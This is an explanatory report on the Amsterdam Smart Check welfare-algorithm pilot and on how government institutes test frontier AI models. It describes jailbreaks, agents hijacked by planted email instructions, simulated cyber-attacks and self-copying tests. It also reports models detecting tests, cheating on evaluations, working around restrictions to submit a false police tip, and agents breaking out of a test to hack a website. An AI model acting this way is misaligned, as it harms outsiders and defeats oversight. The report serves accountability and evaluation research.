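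In tests, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap.

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

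Published accounts disagree about how the city compared Smart Check with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's reprint says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the second account is right, the city could compare the model only with earlier screening, so a change in who applied might explain part of the result.

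The pilot was also small for measuring differences between groups. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the difference would be 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about three points, so chance could explain it. Lighthouse Reports thinks investigations rose because the threshold was too low, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

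The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. By the time the pilot ended, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Whether to build it at all

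Amsterdam had followed much of the advice on responsible AI. It consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte, and all three approved. In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, and its comments led them to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

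The objection has some weight. If 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, a model that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 970 will flag 121 people, 97 of whom are innocent. The city could answer that Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud. It could also say that caseworkers already screened every applicant and sent many innocent people to investigators, which was the problem the city hoped to reduce.

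Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought no amount of adjustment would help. He warned that even if the model treated migrants fairly overall, it could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, which would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a government should use data on other people's past behaviour to judge what someone will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

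Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it was also a choice. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own test had found them biased. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replies that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory too.

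Other critics of welfare algorithms also disagree about which uses are acceptable. Amnesty International opposes any use of AI for welfare decisions, while Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that tests public-sector systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which offering benefit recipients a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition.

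A bias test could not settle the Participation Council's objection, because it does not examine whether an algorithm's purpose is acceptable. The Court of Audit's framework comes closer, since it covers whether an agency regularly weighs an algorithm's risks and uses data proportionately, but the agency still decides whether to continue. Judges can decide that a system goes too far, as they did with SyRI, and so can ministers. One minister halted a promising pilot to detect misuse of personal care budgets because using it nationwide would have required a change in the law.

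In Amsterdam, the elected city council was the obvious body to decide whether to screen applicants in this way. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development, and the city did not ask them to vote on it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said the money might have gone to staff who could contact people in person. The council could have weighed that alternative in 2019, when changing course would have cost almost nothing.

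### Independence and a neutral record

Amsterdam compared its model with its own staff, rechecked flagged applications without harming anyone, and ended the pilot without having to win a court case, things an outside tester usually can't do. But the people who measured the bias also wanted the project to succeed. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because he had political reasons to avoid another scandal. An official under pressure to cut fraud might have used the same results to ask for another year. If an outside body reviewed and published the results, the decision would depend less on who is in office.

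Independence would not fix the labels, because the city had no neutral record of whose applications were wrong. It had only the findings of investigators who had chosen whom to investigate and how thoroughly. A better record would require investigating a random sample of applicants regardless of their score, preferably with two investigators judging each file separately without knowing the applicant's nationality. The data protection authority's 2024 risk report has a chapter on profiling and random samples.

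To measure an error rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, the city would need roughly 1,100 applicants from each group it wanted to compare. It would have to ask these applicants for their bank statements, even though most of them would have done nothing wrong.

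## How government institutes test general-purpose AI models

Amsterdam built Smart Check for one decision, so the city could compare it with the caseworkers who had been making that decision. A general-purpose AI model may write software for one user and advise the next on a tenancy dispute. Two government bodies specialise in testing such models: the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Both concentrate on the most capable models, known as frontier models, and on the damage that people could do with them or that the models could do by themselves. Their work mostly does not cover whether the models serve some groups worse than others.

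### One model, many uses

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that a frontier model can serve many purposes. An institute that tests the model itself, rather than a finished product as the FDA does, therefore has to decide which uses matter.

The number of possible tests grows quickly as an agency adds uses, languages and groups of users. Checking 20 common uses in 10 languages for eight groups of users would mean testing 1,600 combinations. Measuring the error rate for each combination to within three percentage points takes up to 1,067 answers, so the agency would need up to about 1.7 million answers and someone to grade them. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer released a new version.

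Developers also change the standing instructions, filters and tools around a model without releasing a new model. Customers add their own documents and instructions, or turn the model into an agent, a program that can take actions such as sending emails and running code. Users can retrain an open-weight model, whose numerical weights anyone can download, to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

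Testers worried about misuse try to find the most a model can do by giving it good tools and many attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same. A test of how well a model serves ordinary people has to measure its typical answer to an ordinary question.

### Access by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. It has no legal right to see a model, but companies give it access voluntarily, often before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works the same way. It is part of NIST, which also tests face recognition. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

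Developers that cooperate can give testers much more than black-box access. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that don't refuse dangerous requests. Testers can use those versions to measure what information a model can provide about making a pathogen, separately from how well its safeguards block that information. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

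Such arrangements are weak because others can end or obstruct them. In May 2024 a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that the British institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. In July 2026 a committee chair said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. By October, Narayan reported that Britain had kept its access to models before release, after talks with the companies and the US government, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

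Outsiders often can't tell which models the institute has tested. When a member of Parliament asked about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a running commentary. Parliament has also had difficulty questioning the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

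### What the testers look for

The work falls into four main areas.

| Area | What testers want to know | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Can the model find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems? | An agent tries to break into a simulated network |
| Biology and chemistry | Would it help someone without training make a weapon? | Testers compare its advice with that of experts, or see how much novices improve with its help |
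| Safeguards | How hard is it to obtain answers the model should refuse? | Specialists try to get around the safeguards and record how long it takes |
| Autonomy | Could it pursue a long task, or copy itself, without human help? | An agent works through the necessary steps on isolated computers |

The British institute summarised two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. But finding one had come to require more effort. For biological misuse, it took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The best models' success rate on a set of simplified tasks related to copying themselves rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

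The effort needed to get around a safeguard is a sensible measure of its strength, since nobody can make one perfect, but it doesn't settle whether a model is safe enough to release. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, and that the company had released a model anyway. The minister confirmed only that the institute had tested both models beforehand, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A government that blocked every model with a known jailbreak would have blocked every model in the 2025 report. To use such results in deciding on a release, a government would have to specify how many hours of expert effort a safeguard must withstand, and for which kinds of request.

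### An attack on a simulated company

In April 2026 the British institute published an evaluation of the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. One test used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had been able to solve any at that level before April 2025.

A harder test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

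Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Small improvements in reliability can also raise the danger sharply. If every step had the same chance of success, independently of the others, a model would need about a 96% chance on each step to complete all 32 in 30% of attempts. With a 98% chance on each step, it would complete all 32 in 52% of attempts.

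The simulated company had no security staff, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended organisation. A poorly defended organisation is still at risk, because an attacker can try more than once. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

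### An American test of Chinese models

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with other institutions. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test the models without an agreement with the company.

To test resistance to hijacking, CAISI had each model work as an agent and planted malicious instructions in the material it had to process. An agent might open an email telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on American frontier models. In a separate test with a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%.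 The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

A company choosing a model for its email system could use the hijacking result directly. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret for open-weight models, because someone who wants a harmful answer can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

CAISI's comparisons need careful examination because the Commerce Department, which runs it, also expects it to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a warning against foreign AI. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the gaps are too large to depend on small choices of method. But CAISI chose which models to compare and which risks to count, and its mission to defend American technology could influence those choices.

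### Who can insist on a test

In December 2026 the legal powers differ widely.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester | AI Security Institute | CAISI | AI Office |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can it order a company to withdraw one? | No | No | The European Commission, of which it is part, can |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must report serious incidents. Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can demand access to the model through its normal interface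 or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.

The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers don't include premarket approval, so a company can release a model without waiting for the AI Office. The main advantage of these powers over the British and American arrangements is that a company can't avoid a difficult question by withdrawing its cooperation.

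The United States relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

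In December the government and the companies agreed on deadlines for a safety accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

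The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have settled the standards for their controls. British regulators concluded in 2022 that an audit without agreed standards is only advice, and New York's hiring audits show the risk of letting a company pick and pay its own auditor. The accord could still be useful if the auditors get the kind of access OpenAI gave the British institute and publish what they find. If they only check that a company followed its own procedures, outsiders will learn little about its models.

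### The British argument over compulsory access

The House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. It warned that under a voluntary system a company can withhold a new model until after the launch, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on as planned when the institute disagrees with it about safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including no statutory powers to access models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

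Ministers have so far preferred an international agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) offers companies the institute's help with independent evaluation but does not oblige them to accept it. Burnham also suggested that the experts could work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

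Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may be justified, since a full description of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But an expert who works inside a company and needs its permission to publish is in a weak position to contradict it. The experts would need the right to report to the government, whatever the company allowed them to tell the public.

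On 5 December the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before their commercial release, as a standard part of AI development. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and contrasted the institute's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI annually. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing. He said that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

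A company could decide that Britain is too small a market to be worth the trouble, leaving British hospitals and banks without a tool their rivals have. But much of Reynolds's argument concerns laws that would slow AI development, and a right to examine a model before it is sold in Britain need not do that. Companies already let the institute test many of their models, so a legal duty would mainly affect a company that stopped cooperating or wanted to release a model despite a bad result. Britain could also limit the risk by accepting tests done for the EU, a larger market that companies are less likely to give up.

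### When a model recognises a test

Even compulsory access would not make the results fully reliable. Some models can detect when they are probably being tested and then behave differently. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A general-purpose model can acquire such behaviour in training without anyone at the company intending it.

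This weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. A model that helps with an attack during a test has shown that it can, but one that refuses may have recognised the test and might behave differently outside it.

Clean results are limited evidence of safety even when a model can't recognise that it is being tested. As with driverless cars, if testers see no harmful behaviour in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be three in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 harmful conversations a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real conversations, which may not be true if the model can recognise a test.

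Evaluators try to make tests more like ordinary use, and they ask for access to a model's internal workings so that they can look for signs that it has recognised a test. They also want records of how the model behaves after release, which would serve the same purpose as the on-road emissions tests that European regulators added after the Volkswagen scandal. None of these remedies is complete. The AI Security Institute told the government in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

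Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. CAISI reported in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) that some models had found solutions to cyber exercises on the internet instead of working them out. Evaluators can catch this by reading the full record of each attempt, though the records can run to thousands of pages.

### Best performance and everyday reliability

A benchmark score can hide how often a model fails at something simple. Kelly and colleagues (2026), all from Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people. They started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

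Chance alone would produce roughly this drop over a handful of tries. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly on each of five independent tries gets all five right 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Real errors are less evenly spread because some questions are much harder for a model than others.

Governments need different measures for different harms. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts can still help someone plan a cyber-attack, so tests for dangerous abilities rightly look for the model's best attempt. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs the right answer every time. A capability test would therefore be the wrong basis for a ministry to buy a chatbot for benefit claimants, because it doesn't measure how often the chatbot answers correctly.

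Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the Google study, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than with text. A blind person who photographs a medicine label usually can't catch a mistake that a sighted person often could, so the same error rate is more dangerous for them. Kelly and colleagues' remedy of repeating each question with slight variations takes few resources, and an agency could apply it separately to the tasks that disabled people rely on most.

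### Tests that affect real people

A realistic test of an agent lets it act, and its actions can affect people outside the test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

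The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives to an innocent person's door. The House of Commons committee writes in *Guardrails for growth* that AI agents have "broken out of test environments". In September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote a letter about one such case, in which OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

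Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less realistic and may make them easier for an agent to recognise. Testers can limit this problem while still protecting outsiders by building working copies of real websites, or by letting an agent read live pages while a person approves anything it submits. The British institute publishes free software for running agents in isolation. Narayan also said in the October statement that the British government is planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm, and is considering ways to get near misses identified and reported. A duty to report quickly would have helped Philadelphia's police, who could otherwise learn of a false tip only when the company noticed it.

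### Bias and the institutes' remits

In early 2024, Britain's institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described a test for bias in which it asked a model for career advice for a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended diplomacy much more often if the teenager's parents were wealthy. A year later the government changed the institute's name. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle (2025)). The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", Fortune (2025) reported, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start.

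Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety* that the British government had interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating accidental or deliberate harms from AI, so the narrower remit was a choice. The argument for it is that a small team can't test everything, few other bodies can assess whether a model would help build a weapon, and Britain already has an equality law and regulators to enforce it.

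The government itself argued in written evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", according to a hearing published by UK Parliament. The committee did not think this was enough. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the risks particularly acute for groups such as Black and minority ethnic people. It complained that developers can pass liability on to organisations less able to identify the risks, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government had made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

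A simple calculation supports the committee's position. Suppose 500 employers use the same model to screen job applicants, and each has 100 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. The model selects about 30% of applicants overall, and the two groups' true selection rates differ by five percentage points. The margin of error for one employer's comparison is nearly 13 points, so no employer could reliably detect the gap alone. An institute that sent the model 50,000 pairs of applications, identical except for a sign of ethnicity, could measure the gap to within about half a point. The institute would still have to guess how employers phrase their instructions, and each employer would still be responsible for its own threshold.

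In the United States, CAISI's instructions of June 2025 give priority to demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and do not mention discrimination. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. CAISI does test for one kind of political bias, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That test does not measure how a model treats Black or disabled applicants.

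The EU's remit is broader. The preamble to the AI Act lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose models, so the AI Office could use its new powers to examine them. But under the code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance, they must always assess four risks: weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They have to analyse discrimination only if they identify it as a systemic risk of their own model.

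Government institutes have done some testing of models in different languages. In 2025 an international group led by Singapore, which included the British institute, published a test of the safeguards on two open-weight models. The group tested them in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and found the safeguards generally somewhat weaker outside English. Speakers of those languages may therefore get less protection from harmful answers, but the group did not measure whether they get worse help with ordinary questions.

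Neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published a comparison of how models treat people with disabilities or speakers of different dialects. Academic researchers have shown that the dialect comparison is feasible. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave several language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without stating the writer's race. In a hypothetical murder trial with no other evidence, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of standard American English. Those models are now old, and no court sentences people this way. But the method needs only black-box access, so an institute could repeat it on each new model, with questions about jobs, loans or benefits,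 in the weeks before release when it already has the model for security tests.
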